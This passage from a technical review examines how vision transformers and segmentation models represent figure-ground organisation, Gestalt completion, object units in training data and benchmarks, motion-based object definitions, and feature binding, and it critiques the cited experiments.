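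The last column shows that the embeddings contain more information about these cues than the original probes used. With DINOv2-Large, a probe trained directly on the symmetry images reached 81.8%, while the probe trained on photographs scored only 55.2%. The embeddings encoded symmetry, but this information had little connection with the direction that separates figure from ground in photographs. Direct training also raised the scores for convexity greatly. It made hardly any difference for surroundedness in the strongest models, so that cue appears to be much more closely tied to figure and ground.

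Large models generally did better than smaller ones, except on convexity and symmetry, where the difference wasn't significant. Models trained to name objects, except DeiT-III, were less robust to new textures than masked-image and image-text models. Figure-ground information usually peaked in the middle layers. Probes on early layers did fairly well on photographs but were near chance on the artificial images, which suggests that they relied on features that merely correlate with foreground objects in photographs.

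### Continuity between identical blobs

Figure-ground labels can't separate the twins, because both are foreground. The identical blobs in *I Walk the Line* are a closer match to the twins. The two blobs in each image were only 5 to 12 pixels apart, so proximity helped the quadratic same-object probes less than it would with widely separated objects.

To test continuity, the study disrupted the outlines in two ways. In one set of images, it rotated each patch in place by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the other, it shuffled the patches among the positions that the blobs occupied. The table gives each model's best accuracy on intact blobs and on either kind of scrambled image. Always guessing the more common answer would give 50.1% accuracy, and the last column shows how much of the accuracy above that level remained after scrambling.

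| Model | Intact (%) | Scrambled (%) | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2 | 85.1 | 85% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7 | 87.2 | 76% |
| MAE | 99.0 | 87.3 | 76% |
| Supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5 | 84.7 | 76% |
| Supervised, 32-pixel patches | 95.5 | 83.6 | 74% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3 | 81.3 | 76% |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4 | 82.8 | 81% |

Breaking up the outlines lowered accuracy in all seven models, by 6.1 to 11.9 percentage points. On a second set of images with thin open curves instead of blobs, the drop was 9.4 to 16.6 points. But the probes kept about three quarters or more of their gain over the baseline after the scrambling. Proximity probably accounts for much of the remaining gain. Rotation also leaves a blob's plain interior looking the same, so only the patches on the edge change.

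The loss of continuity may not explain the whole drop. The paper describes training the probes on intact blobs and testing them on scrambled ones, so they may have lost some accuracy simply because the test images differed from the training images. Training a separate probe on scrambled images would show how much accuracy could be recovered. The results still fit the view that continuity adds something to proximity and similarity, especially since all the models show the same pattern. They also show that MAE can separate identical shapes as well as DINOv2 does, although MAE came last when Li, Salehi and colleagues probed photographs.

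### Attention heads that respond to a continuous contour

The same study looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. It took one patch on a blob's edge and measured how much the neighbouring edge patches attended to it. It then rotated the contents of that patch by a quarter turn, which kept the same pixels but broke the line. The continuity index divides one measurement by the other:

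S = (highest attention from a neighbour when the line continues) ÷ (highest attention from a neighbour when the patch is rotated)

If the strongest neighbouring patch gave the target 24% of its attention when the edge continued and 3% when it didn't, the index S would be 8. The study set any value below 1 to 1, so S doesn't distinguish heads that ignore continuity from heads that attend more to broken lines.

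A head could get a high score by matching edges that run in the same direction, whether or not they meet. To test this, the study also slid the target piece gradually out of line. In the highest-scoring heads, the index peaked when the edge lined up and fell as the piece moved away. Since sliding a piece doesn't turn it, direction alone is unlikely to explain the peak.

Most of the high-scoring heads were in the first four layers. In two untrained transformers, every head after the first layer had an index of 1, so the responses in later layers came from learning. Heads also scored fairly consistently across different types of image. The study computed the index for all 144 heads of each model on blobs, open curves and photographed objects from ImageNet, and the correlation between pairs of image sets averaged *r* = 0.664 (about 44% shared variation). The agreement with photographs matters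 most, because we could learn little about ordinary vision from a head that responded only to smooth artificial blobs.

To find out whether these heads affect the same-object signal, the study removed the five with the highest index from the layers before each probe. It replaced each head's output with that head's average output, which deletes what the head contributes about the particular image while keeping activity at a typical level. If the heads contribute continuity in particular, accuracy should fall more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. The measure of this was

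selectivity = (drop in accuracy on intact blobs) − (drop in accuracy on scrambled blobs)

General damage to the network would tend to lower both accuracies. The study also removed 20 random sets of heads for comparison, each matching the continuity set in the number of heads per layer. Removing the continuity heads was typically more selective than removing random heads in at least one layer of each model.

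The criterion of "at least one layer" is easy to meet when each model has 12 layers, and the main results show the layer with the most selective effect. However, some of the random sets probably included heads that respond to continuity, which would make the comparison stricter. The paper calls its ablation results "positive, but somewhat preliminary", which seems right. The evidence that certain heads respond to continuous contours is considerably stronger than the evidence that the same-object signal depends on them. The experiment also measures a probe's accuracy, so it doesn't show that removing the heads changes the model's output.

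### The convexity head in BEiT

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, measured how BEiT fills in hidden image patches. The model chooses from a fixed list of visual tokens, each of which stands for a kind of patch. Arnold and Gröbner generated 10,000 images of black darts, four-sided shapes with a notch like an arrowhead, on a white background, and hid the notch. BEiT usually filled the gap with black, which turned the dart into a convex triangle, rather than with white, which would have kept the dart's concave shape.

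They looked for the parts of the network that pushed towards this result by measuring how much each attention head favoured black tokens over white ones:

Attribution(*c*) = (*o*ᵀ*W*)[figure tokens] − (*o*ᵀ*W*)[ground tokens]

Here *c* is a head, *o* is its output for a hidden patch and *W* is the table of vectors for the visual tokens. Suppose *o* is (0.5, 0.2), the black token's vector is (2, 1) and the white token's is (1, 3). The black token gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 and the white token gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, so the attribution is +0.1. A positive value counts as a push towards convexity and a negative value as a push towards concavity.

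Across the network, the balance stayed near zero until the last layer, where it shifted towards the convex completion but varied a lot between images. Among the early heads, L0H9 (head 9 in layer 0, the first layer) stood out with a small but consistent positive value. A later head, L9H6, had the opposite effect. Arnold and Gröbner suggest that L0H9 introduces a weak bias that the later layers build on.

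They tested this by multiplying L0H9's output by 0.3. BEiT's predictions, which had been closer to the triangle, became closer to the dart, and the notch reappeared in the reconstructions they show. This result is more direct than a change in a probe's accuracy, because weakening one head changed the model's own output.

It is much less clear that the head carries convexity. In every image, the figure was black and the ground was white, so making the figure convex always meant filling the gap with black. A head that favoured black regardless of shape would also receive a positive attribution, and weakening it would make white more likely, as observed. Arnold and Gröbner don't report a control with the contrast reversed. With white darts on black, a head that favours convexity should push towards filling the gap with white, while one that favours black should push towards keeping the notch.

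Reversing the contrast wouldn't rule out every simple explanation. The dart borders its notch on two sides, so a head that copied the colour of nearby patches would fill the notch with the dart's colour, whatever it was. Hiding a piece of background beside a straight edge would help test for this. The head's position in the first layer is another reason for caution, because each embedding there holds only its own patch's contents and location, and a hidden patch has only a placeholder and a location. A head in that layer could collect colours from nearby patches, but no earlier layer has computed the dart's shape.

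*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* provides independent evidence that BEiT responds to convexity to some extent. Its two BEiT models scored 63.2% and 65.9% on convexity images whose colours and textures were random and swapped between regions. This makes it more plausible that convexity plays some part in BEiT's completions, but it is not evidence about L0H9. Arnold and Gröbner say they tried a range of scaling factors on several heads, but they show results only for L0H9, so it is unclear whether weakening almost any first-layer head would have had a similar effect.

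### Completion from distant parts of an image

In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied completion in MAE and varied the contrast in one of their main tests. MAE's encoder processes the visible patches, and its decoder uses the result to draw the hidden ones. These drawings can show whether a completion depends only on the area next to the gap or also on more distant parts of the image.

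In one experiment, they hid one dot of a symmetrical arrangement and moved its visible mirror partner up or down by as much as 12 pixels, leaving everything near the gap unchanged. In the examples they show, the dot that MAE drew moved with its distant partner, and it became fainter when they removed the partner or disturbed the symmetry of the other dots. In another experiment, they hid a segment of a broken contour and rotated five distant segments but not the two neighbouring ones, which also changed what MAE drew. A model that only continued the nearest edges would have drawn the same thing each time. They also opened more gaps elsewhere in a contour, but this had no simple effect on the completion, so the evidence for closure is weak.

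To set local and global cues against each other, they used a cross with one arm hidden. The edges next to the gap suggest a straight boundary with no arm, but the symmetry of the whole shape suggests a fourth arm. They measured the error between MAE's reconstruction and each answer. The 72 versions varied in size, rotation and gap width, and they included both dark-on-light and light-on-dark images, so a general preference for black couldn't produce a consistent result.

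Researchers compared the original MAE with two copies trained further, one on 100,000 photographs and the other on "texforms" of those photographs, which keep much of the texture and some coarse form but break up the objects. Smaller errors mean closer agreement.

| Model | Error from no arm | Error from a fourth arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original MAE | 0.2245 | 0.0496 |
| Further training on photographs | 0.2690 | 0.0731 |
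| Further training on texforms | 0.0074 | 0.2468 |

The first two models usually restored the arm, but the model trained on texforms left it out. On a second shape, a circle with lobes, the original model's preference for the symmetrical answer was weaker, but training on texforms again moved completions towards the local answer. Li, Lin and colleagues conclude that whole objects in the training images help sustain completions that depend on the overall shape.

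The comparison between photographs and texforms is good because both copies started from the same model and were trained on matched sets of images. But for the cross, the local answer is to leave the space beside the straight edge empty, and a model that had become worse at drawing anything in a gap would also leave it empty. The texform model may have declined in this way, because it also drew much fainter edges between the discs of Kanizsa squares, with an average edge strength of 0.043 against 0.152 for the photograph model. It hadn't lost the ability altogether, since it could still complete a straight edge in the example shown. The experiment also used one training run for each kind of image, and it shows how training changes a model that already makes such completions, not how they first arise.

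Li, Lin and colleagues next exchanged the encoders and decoders of the two copies. They scored the preference for the fourth arm as

P = (error from no arm − error from a fourth arm) ÷ (sum of the two errors)

so that +1 means a perfect fourth arm and −1 means no arm at all. The photograph-trained encoder and decoder together scored +0.831. With the texform decoder, the same encoder scored −0.589, and with the texform encoder, the photograph-trained decoder scored −0.974. It would be tempting to infer that both halves carry part of the grouping. But the two copies trained separately for 500 passes through their images, and each decoder may simply have become poor at reading the other's encoder, as Li, Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

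### Removing heads from the decoder

The MAE decoder has 128 attention heads. Li, Lin and colleagues ranked them by copying each head's activity between images with an aligned contour and images with a disrupted one. A head ranked highly if copying its activity from the aligned image improved the completion in the disrupted image, and copying in the other direction worsened the completion in the aligned image. They ranked the heads using 24 images and tested the effect of removing the highest-ranked ones on 40 others, so that they didn't choose and evaluate heads on the same images.

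With no heads removed, the error in the hidden part of the contour was 55.96 (in thousandths). Removing the top head raised it to 60.37, removing the top eight to 74.41, and removing the top 32 to 80.68. That is almost as high as the intact decoder's error when the visible contour was disrupted, 81.69. Without these heads, the decoder seems unable to benefit from the alignment.

The 32 heads are a quarter of the decoder, so removing them might impair drawing in general, not just contour completion. Li, Lin and colleagues don't report removing random heads for comparison in this test. They do for the Kanizsa squares, where removing the highest-ranked heads generally did more damage than removing the same number of random ones, but there they ranked the heads and measured the damage on the same images.

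The important heads also differed between tasks. Of the 16 heads that mattered most for completing a line, none were among the 16 that mattered most for the accuracy of Kanizsa edges, and only two were among those that mattered most for the preference for a fourth arm. The same few decoder heads are therefore unlikely to produce most of the effect in all three tasks. This doesn't show that each Gestalt cue has its own heads, because the tasks also differed in their shapes, gaps and scoring. Even within the Kanizsa task, scoring edges by strength instead of position changed the ranking of heads considerably.

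## How training data define an object for segmentation models

The models in the earlier experiments learned without object outlines, so researchers had to infer from embeddings, attention or reconstructions which patches belonged together. A segmentation model returns a mask that shows where an object, such as a deer, ends. But it also learned from masks, and someone had to decide beforehand whether a deer's antler, for example, should have its own mask.

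### From a click to several masks

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, takes a picture and a prompt, such as a click on an object or a box around it. It has no list of classes. A large vision transformer turns the picture into a grid of embeddings. A much smaller network turns the click into a vector that encodes its position and whether the user wants to include or exclude that point. The mask decoder then uses attention to update the click vector and the grid with information from each other. It produces one vector for each mask and multiplies it by the embedding at every location in an enlarged grid. Locations where the product is positive belong to the mask. SAM 2 extended the design to video by adding a memory of earlier frames.

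A single click often fits several objects. A click on the pale deer's antler could mean the antler, the head or the whole animal. Suppose annotators outlined each equally often. A model with a single output, trained pixel by pixel to match them, would do best by predicting, for each pixel, the share of outlines that include it, which is 1 for the antler, 2/3 for the rest of the head and 1/3 for the rest of the body. With a cut-off at 0.5, it would return the head every time, even when the user wanted the antler or the whole animal.

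SAM instead returns three masks for a single click, which is usually enough for a whole, a part and a subpart. Each training example still has only one correct outline, and only the mask that fits it best contributes to the loss. Suppose the click is on a deer's antler and the correct outline shows the head. The losses might be 0.7 for the antler mask, 0.1 for the head mask and 0.6 for the deer mask. Averaging them would push all three masks towards the head. Using only the lowest loss avoids pushing the antler and deer masks towards the head, so each output can specialise.

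This loss does not specify which of the three masks is the object. SAM ranks the masks by estimating how much each one overlaps with the correct outline. In training, the outline treated as correct was the one in the dataset, so the ranking also depends on what the dataset's makers chose to outline.

### Where the training masks came from

SAM's training set has about 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs. Annotators began by correcting masks from an early version of the model, and they outlined whatever they could name or describe, "stuff" as well as "things". In the next stage, the model filled in high-confidence masks and annotators added the objects it had missed. In the final stage, the model generated masks without annotators, using a regular grid of points on each photograph as prompts. A filter kept masks that were predicted to overlap closely with the true object and whose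 shape hardly changed when the cut-off for including a pixel moved slightly. Nearly all of the published masks come from this stage.

A region gets into SAM's training data if it resembles what annotators outlined earlier and has a stable edge. It doesn't have to be something that has a name, holds together or can be moved. A logo printed on a bottle has a very stable edge, which may be why SAM so often gives logos their own masks.

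It is hard to tell from SAM alone how much the labels matter, because its images, architecture and labels were introduced together. A recent counting experiment separates these factors better. In *Counting Beyond Instances*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,330 photographs of things that people can count individually or in groups, such as grapes or bunches, shoes or pairs, and beads or bracelets. Annotators marked both the individuals and the groups in each photograph, an average of 67 individuals and 8 groups. The benchmark, BunchCount, leaves out photographs in which the groups were unclear.

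Wang and colleagues then trained CountGD, which counts things by locating each one, on individuals only, groups only, or a mixture. The table shows the average difference between the model's count and the correct count on 310 test photographs, whose categories did not appear in training. The last row is for GICount, their modified version of CountGD.

| Model and training labels | Error when asked for individuals | Error when asked for groups |
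|---|---|---|
| CountGD, individuals only | 10.92 | 61.73 |
| CountGD, groups only | 73.95 | 1.38 |
| CountGD, both | 13.54 | 9.21 |
| GICount, both | 12.20 | 1.85 |

The first two models share an architecture and were trained on the same photographs, yet each fails badly at the other's task. The correct counts for the two tasks differ by about 59 on average across the dataset, so an error of 61.73 on groups is roughly the error expected from a model that kept counting beads when the task was to count bracelets. This is strong evidence that the labels, rather than the photographs, determined what these models treated as one object.

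Mixing the two kinds of label helped only partly. GICount also learns from a record of which individuals make up each group. Its extra loss for each pair of samples is

max(0, *d*⁺ − *d*⁻ + *m*) + *d*⁺

where *d*⁺ is the distance between the representation of a phrase such as "pile of" and the combined representation of several apples from one pile. The distance *d*⁻ is the same for apples taken from different piles, and *m* is the margin by which *d*⁻ should exceed *d*⁺. The loss falls as "pile of" comes to match real piles better than arbitrary sets of apples. With it, the error on groups dropped from 9.21 to 1.85. The improvement came from telling the model more about how annotators had grouped things, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion about labels.

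General-purpose models did worse on the test photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 15.94 individuals and 5.46 groups on average, and Claude Opus 5 by 22.05 and 10.26. But on a separate validation set, their errors on groups were only 0.62 and 0.52. A few crowded photographs probably account for much of the test error, since GPT-5.6 Sol's root-mean-square error on groups, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 18.57. These models may well recognize bracelets but miscount them when there are many.

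### The cat or the cat's ear

BunchCount's prompts specify which unit to count, but most segmentation benchmarks supply a point and a single correct mask, so a model can score poorly for choosing a different but reasonable unit. If a cat's ear covers 4% of the visible cat, a model that outlines the ear perfectly gets an IoU of 0.04 when the correct mask covers the whole visible cat.

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on grouping. Most of these models answer in text and can't draw a mask, so the researchers divided each photograph into superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour and texture. They started from the superpixel that contained a marked point and asked the model which neighbouring superpixels belonged to the same object. They merged the chosen ones with the first and repeated the question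 until the model added nothing more.

When the point lay on a cat's ear, the answer could reasonably be the ear or the whole cat. Ramachandran and colleagues steered models towards the larger unit with a test they call "apostrophe-s". They told the model to read the marked region as part of a possessive phrase, so that "the cat's ear" referred to the cat. This often worked, but it means that part of the score reflects how well the experimenters' wording matched the dataset's definition of an object.

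| Model | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 80.87 |
| SAM 2, restricted to the same superpixels | 72.35 |
| GPT-4o | 59.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 21.64 |
| Perfect answers to every question | 81.77 |

GPT-4o trails SAM 2 by about 22 points, but superpixels account for more than 8 of those points, because SAM 2 loses that much when it also has to use them. These general-purpose models are all old now, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

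The choice of photographs also favours SAM. Ramachandran and colleagues selected 100 from COCO by clicking on several points of an object and checking whether SAM returned much the same mask each time. This is a sensible way to avoid ambiguous cases, but it means that SAM's own consistency determined which objects were included, and SAM and its successor then set the standard for the others. A photograph of a cat whose ear SAM tended to outline separately would probably have been excluded, although it would have been one of the more informative ones.

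### Asking for a concept

SAM 3, published in November 2025, also takes a noun phrase or an example region as a prompt, which settles some of the ambiguity of a click. But the model must then also decide whether the picture contains anything that fits the prompt. A separate component, the presence head, estimates whether the concept appears anywhere in the picture. By default, the model accepts a phrase if its confidence is at least 0.5.

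*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAFE, a benchmark that tests whether such models respond to the concept or just to something that suggests it. CAFE keeps the object's outline and changes its surface pattern, surroundings or material, whereas earlier tests removed or replaced the object. Each edited picture comes with one phrase that fits the target and one misleading phrase. An AI model proposed the edits and an image generator carried them out. Human reviewers then cut the 48,423 results to 2,146, keeping a picture only if at least two of three reviewers found the edit reliable and the meaning clear.

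The table shows how often SAM 3 accepted the misleading phrase for the target. A "swap" is a worse failure, in which the model also fails to find the target from the correct phrase.

| What changed | Example | Fitting phrase | Misleading phrase | Pictures | Misleading phrase accepted | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface pattern | a suitcase with giraffe markings | "suitcase" | "giraffe" | 1,111 | 10.3% | 1.9% |
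| Surroundings | a teddy bear in the snow | "teddy bear" | "polar bear" | 593 | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Material | an aeroplane shape made of cloud | "cloud" | "real airplane" | 442 | 66.3% | 37.8% |

Overall, SAM 3 accepted 21.2% of the misleading phrases. In almost all of these cases (20.5% of all misleading phrases), its mask overlapped the target with an IoU of at least 0.3, so the model was finding the right region for the wrong concept. A benchmark that scored only the mask would have missed most of these errors.

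Liang and colleagues conclude that good masks don't imply that a model represents the concept faithfully. Their best evidence comes from Grounded SAM 2, which combines a separate text-based detector with SAM 2. It accepted 94.5% of the misleading phrases, although its masks for fitting phrases were about equally good in all three categories. Its swap rate was low (1.1%) only because it tended to accept both phrases. Such a system mostly finds the region that best matches a request and rarely reports that nothing matches.

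The evidence against SAM 3 is narrower and mostly concerns changes of material. The model rejected "giraffe" and similar phrases about nine times in ten, so it isn't simply matching surface patterns, and changed surroundings misled it even less often. Pictures with changed materials make up about a fifth of the total but account for nearly two thirds of its false acceptances. On those pictures, the correlation between its decisions to accept a phrase and the correct decisions was −0.241, compared with 0.857 for changed surroundings.

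Material is also where the labelling rule is most open to dispute. People commonly call a bronze horse "a horse", and in that sense a dove carved from amethyst is a dove. CAFE's misleading phrase for such a carving is "living dove", which is wrong only because of the word "living". SAM 3 may have learned what doves look like without learning to use that word, especially if its training phrases seldom required it. Testing "dove", "living dove" and "crystal dove" on the same picture would show whether the model ignores the adjective or misidentifies the material.

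Liang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 check whether SAM 3's masks fitted the phrase. False acceptances fell from 66.3% to 29.2% for changed materials and from 21.2% to 13.5% overall, but rose from 7.9% to 12.0% for changed surroundings. Each picture in the benchmark has only one edited target, so the results don't show how the models would behave if a real dove sat next to the crystal one.

### Objects defined by what moves together

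A rule for what counts as one object can also come from motion instead of annotators' outlines. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition based on Spelke's work with infants, in which two pieces of material belong to one object if neither moves much relative to the other, whatever action sets one of them in sustained motion. If their velocities are *v*₁ and *v*₂, the size of *v*₁ − *v*₂ must be close to zero compared with the overall motion.

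Their network, EISEN, learns this from video and then segments still pictures. For any two points in a video, training follows three rules:

- If both points belong to the same moving region, they count as parts of one object.
- If one moves and the other doesn't, they count as parts of different objects.
- If neither moves, the pair teaches the network nothing.

The third rule matters because most things in a video are not moving at any given moment. A network trained to label each point as "object" or "not object" from motion would wrongly learn that a stationary mug is background.

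Another difficulty is that inanimate things usually move only when something carries them. In a video of a robot arm lifting a lid, the arm and the lid move together and look like one object. To separate them, Chen and colleagues trained their network, EISEN, in rounds. The arm moves most often, so the network learns to segment it first. The next round ignores motion in regions the network already segments confidently and treats the remaining motion as a separate object. On the Bridge robot videos, the average overlap with the correct masks rose from 0.336 after the first round to 0.453 after the second and 0.551 after the third. Two standard networks trained on COCO's hand-drawn outlines scored only 0.070 and 0.175, but unlike EISEN, they had not trained on videos of this kind.

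A fairer comparison used simulated rooms, where all the networks learned from the same estimated motion. EISEN scored 0.638 on new test scenes, and the best of the others scored 0.467. Learning from complete outlines instead raised EISEN's score only slightly, to 0.675. However, an invisible force pushed the objects in these rooms while the background stayed still, so the motion signal was much cleaner than in ordinary video. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not handle things that people rarely see moving, such as houses and street signs.

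### A predicted push

Venkatesh and colleagues turned the definition into a question that one can put to a trained model: if something pushed here, what else would move? Their model, SpelkeNet, has 7 billion parameters. It learned from a large collection of videos to predict optical flow, which is a map of how each small region of a picture moves from one frame to the next. To segment an object in a photograph, they proceed as follows:

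1. They give the model the photograph and specify that the camera is still, so that any motion must come from the things in the scene.
2. They choose a point and add a small arrow of motion there, the "virtual poke".
3. The model fills in the motion of the rest of the picture, one region at a time.
4. They repeat this for eight directions, with three random completions for each.
5. They score every location by how well its predicted motion follows the pokes, and keep the locations above a cut-off that the program chooses from the spread of scores.

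For *R* pokes, the score of location *u* is

score(*u*) = (1/*R*) × Σ *f*ᵣ · *E*ᵣ(*u*)

where *f*ᵣ is the arrow of poke *r* and *E*ᵣ(*u*) is the average motion that the model predicts at *u*. Imagine a mug on a table with a glass just to its right. One poke moves the mug to the right, (2, 0), and the other moves it upwards, (0, 2):

| Location | Motion after the push right | Motion after the push up | Score |
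|---|---|---|---|
| Mug's handle | (1.8, 0) | (0, 1.6) | (3.6 + 3.2) ÷ 2 = 3.4 |
| Glass | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Table | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Pushing the mug to the right would knock it into the glass, so a single push might group the two as one object. The upward push separates them, and any cut-off between 1 and 3.4 includes the handle and excludes the glass.

SpelkeNet generates random completions because the same pull can have more than one outcome. If something pulls a person's hand, the hand might move alone or the whole person might move. An earlier method, Counterfactual World Models, made a single prediction, which tended to blur such possibilities together. SpelkeNet can produce each of them in separate runs, and the average of those runs shows which regions usually move with the hand.

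Venkatesh and colleagues compared the methods on SpelkeBench, their 500-image set of movable things. Each method received one point per object. The first score is the share of objects found, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99.

| Model | Objects found | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.541 | 0.681 |
| SAM 2 | 0.482 | 0.623 |
| Counterfactual World Models | 0.327 | 0.481 |
| DINO | 0.271 | 0.499 |
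| DINOv2-Large | 0.252 | 0.493 |

SpelkeNet did best, although it was not trained on masks. But the benchmark was designed around SpelkeNet's definition of an object, and SAM 2 was trained on data that followed a different one. When the models had to find every object without being given any points, SAM 2 found more of the objects (0.62 against 0.46) and had a higher mean IoU (0.68 against 0.57). However, only 11% of its masks matched an object in the benchmark, compared with 35% of SpelkeNet's, which gave SpelkeNet the better combined score (0.38 against 0.17).

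SAM 2's mean IoU was higher without a point (0.68) than with one (0.62) because of how the masks are scored. Without a point, the evaluation matches each object with a suitable mask from all those SAM 2 produced, whereas with a point, SAM 2 has to select the right unit itself. This suggests that SAM 2 can often outline the movable object but doesn't reliably select it over a logo or a part. If so, its disadvantage on SpelkeBench comes largely from a different rule about what to outline, and much less from a failure to detect where objects end.

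An image-editing test gives somewhat more independent support to the motion-based masks. In 100 real photographs, a program had to move or rotate an object, and the benchmark supplied a picture of the correct result. Venkatesh and colleagues ran four editing programs, each with masks from SAM and from SpelkeNet. With all four programs, the edited object overlapped more with its correct position when SpelkeNet supplied the mask. The gains ranged from 0.081 to 0.143, and with the best editor the overlap rose from 0.633 to 0.776. When a mask covers only part of an object in this test, the rest of the object stays behind.

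Defining an object by what moves together still leaves a choice of unit. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the object at the bottom of a stack, SpelkeNet's segment included everything resting on it. They present this as a sign that the model has some understanding of support, which is plausible, but the same segment would count as an error on a benchmark that outlines each object in the stack separately. The unit can also depend on how the object is moved, since lifting a bracelet moves all the beads but a fingertip can slide a single bead along the string.

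A high score on any of these benchmarks thus shows that a model's masks agree with a particular rule, whether that rule came from annotators, a phrase or someone's idea of a typical push. To test whether a model has learned more than the rule, researchers could photograph pairs of things that look alike but hold together differently. One picture might show a block painted in two colours, and another two loose blocks, one of each colour, with a visible seam. The researchers would then push the blocks and record what moved. The objects should be unfamiliar, so that the model can't rely on how annotators usually outline them, and the prompt should ask for everything that would move with the marked point. A model that joined the painted halves and separated the loose blocks would have used evidence of how the material holds together. If it drew the same boundary in both pictures, it would probably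 be following colour, even if its masks of familiar objects were accurate.

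## Whether features are assigned to the right object

Even a model that separates two objects correctly may mix up their colours. Suppose one picture shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and another shows a blue square on the left and a red circle on the right. Any two patches that lie on the same object in one picture also do in the other, so even perfect same-object judgments don't distinguish the two pictures.

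A list of features doesn't distinguish the pictures either, because both contain red, blue, a square and a circle. If the pictures are equally likely, someone who has only the list needs one more bit of information to tell which picture it describes. Feature binding provides that bit by matching each color to its shape.

### Binding as information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turned this idea into a measure. They describe each scene by two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code *F* records which features are present, and the object code *O* records which combinations of features are present:

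| Scene | *F*: red, blue, square, circle | *O*: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square and red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The binding information in a representation *Z* is

B(*Z*) = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *Z*)

where H(*O*) is the uncertainty about the object code beforehand, in bits, and H(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Z* is known. In the example, H(*O*) is 1.

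Some of this information may come from detecting features alone. If a picture contains nothing green, for instance, that rules out every green object. A second version of the measure therefore subtracts what the representation reveals about the features:

B\*(*Z*) = B(*Z*) − [H(*F*) − H(*F* | *Z*)]

To estimate these quantities, Huang and colleagues train probes on a frozen model and use their average loss in place of the remaining uncertainty. The loss for one picture is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. A probe that always gave the correct scene a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the estimated binding information would be 0.85 bits. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a poor probe makes B(*Z*) look too small. However, a poor feature probe makes the second measure, B\*(*Z*), look too large.

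Huang and colleagues prove that, under this definition, processing an image can't add binding information. No layer of a network can therefore contain more of it than the raw pixels, even though nobody would say that a camera binds features. The estimates are still informative because the probes have limited power, so they measure how much binding information a fairly simple readout can recover from a representation.

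### The summary token and the patches

The main test used artificial pictures with eight possible colours and eight possible shapes. Each picture contained 18 non-overlapping objects in six of the colours and six of the shapes, so each colour and each shape belonged to three objects on average. The object codes in the test set had 39.9 bits of uncertainty, 7.0 of them about the features. Huang and colleagues trained a probe for each combination, such as "red square", and gave it the correct answers for the combinations earlier in the list, because the presence of one object affects the probability that the others are present.

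The researchers probed the last layer of DINOv2-Large. For the summary token, they compared linear probes, quadratic probes and four-layer neural networks. For the patches, each probe used a learned query to compute a weighted average of the patches, then applied a quadratic function to the result.

| What the probe received | Probe | Binding information (bits) | Share of the total | Share beyond features |
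|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Neural network | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention and quadratic | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The neural network was right about 98% of the time on single features and about 90% of the time on combinations. For combinations, always answering "absent" would have been right 71.9% of the time. The summary token evidently records which colours and shapes are in the picture much better than it records which go together.

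Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information, because their probes recovered less than half. A better probe might recover more, but the neural network probe had about 46 times as many weights as the quadratic probe and recovered only 1.5 bits more, so there may not be much left to recover. Another quadratic probe used one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape, so that "red square" and "red circle" shared their weights for red. It lost only 2.4 bits, which suggests that much of the information takes the form of products between colour and shape.

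*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports an even larger gap in SigLIP, a model trained on images and text. The task was to identify the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 other objects, some of which shared its colour or shape. Each picture was paired with an edited copy in which the target had swapped colour, shape or both with another object, so the overall counts of colours and shapes stayed the same. A probe's output counted as correct only if it was correct for both pictures, which would happen 2.8% of the time by guessing. Accuracy was 3.2% for a probe on the model's own summary and 3.5% for one on a plain average of the patches. It rose to 93.5% for a probe with a learned attention query and 99.3% for one that received the target's true location. With no other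 objects in the picture, every probe was correct at least 99.6% of the time.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. SigLIP divides the picture into 729 patches, so a target that touches four of them contributes about 0.5% of the averaged embedding, while changes to the other objects affect much more of it. By their measure, this embedding varied 7 to 15 times as much with irrelevant objects as with the target. For the attention probe, the ratio was about 0.3.

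The gap was smaller in photographs, where the probes had to answer pairs of questions, such as the colours of the upper and the lower animal. The attention probe answered both questions correctly in 17.0% of pairs, compared with about 4% for the pooled embeddings and 33.0% for a probe given the target's location. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute this low ceiling largely to noisy labels and multicoloured objects.

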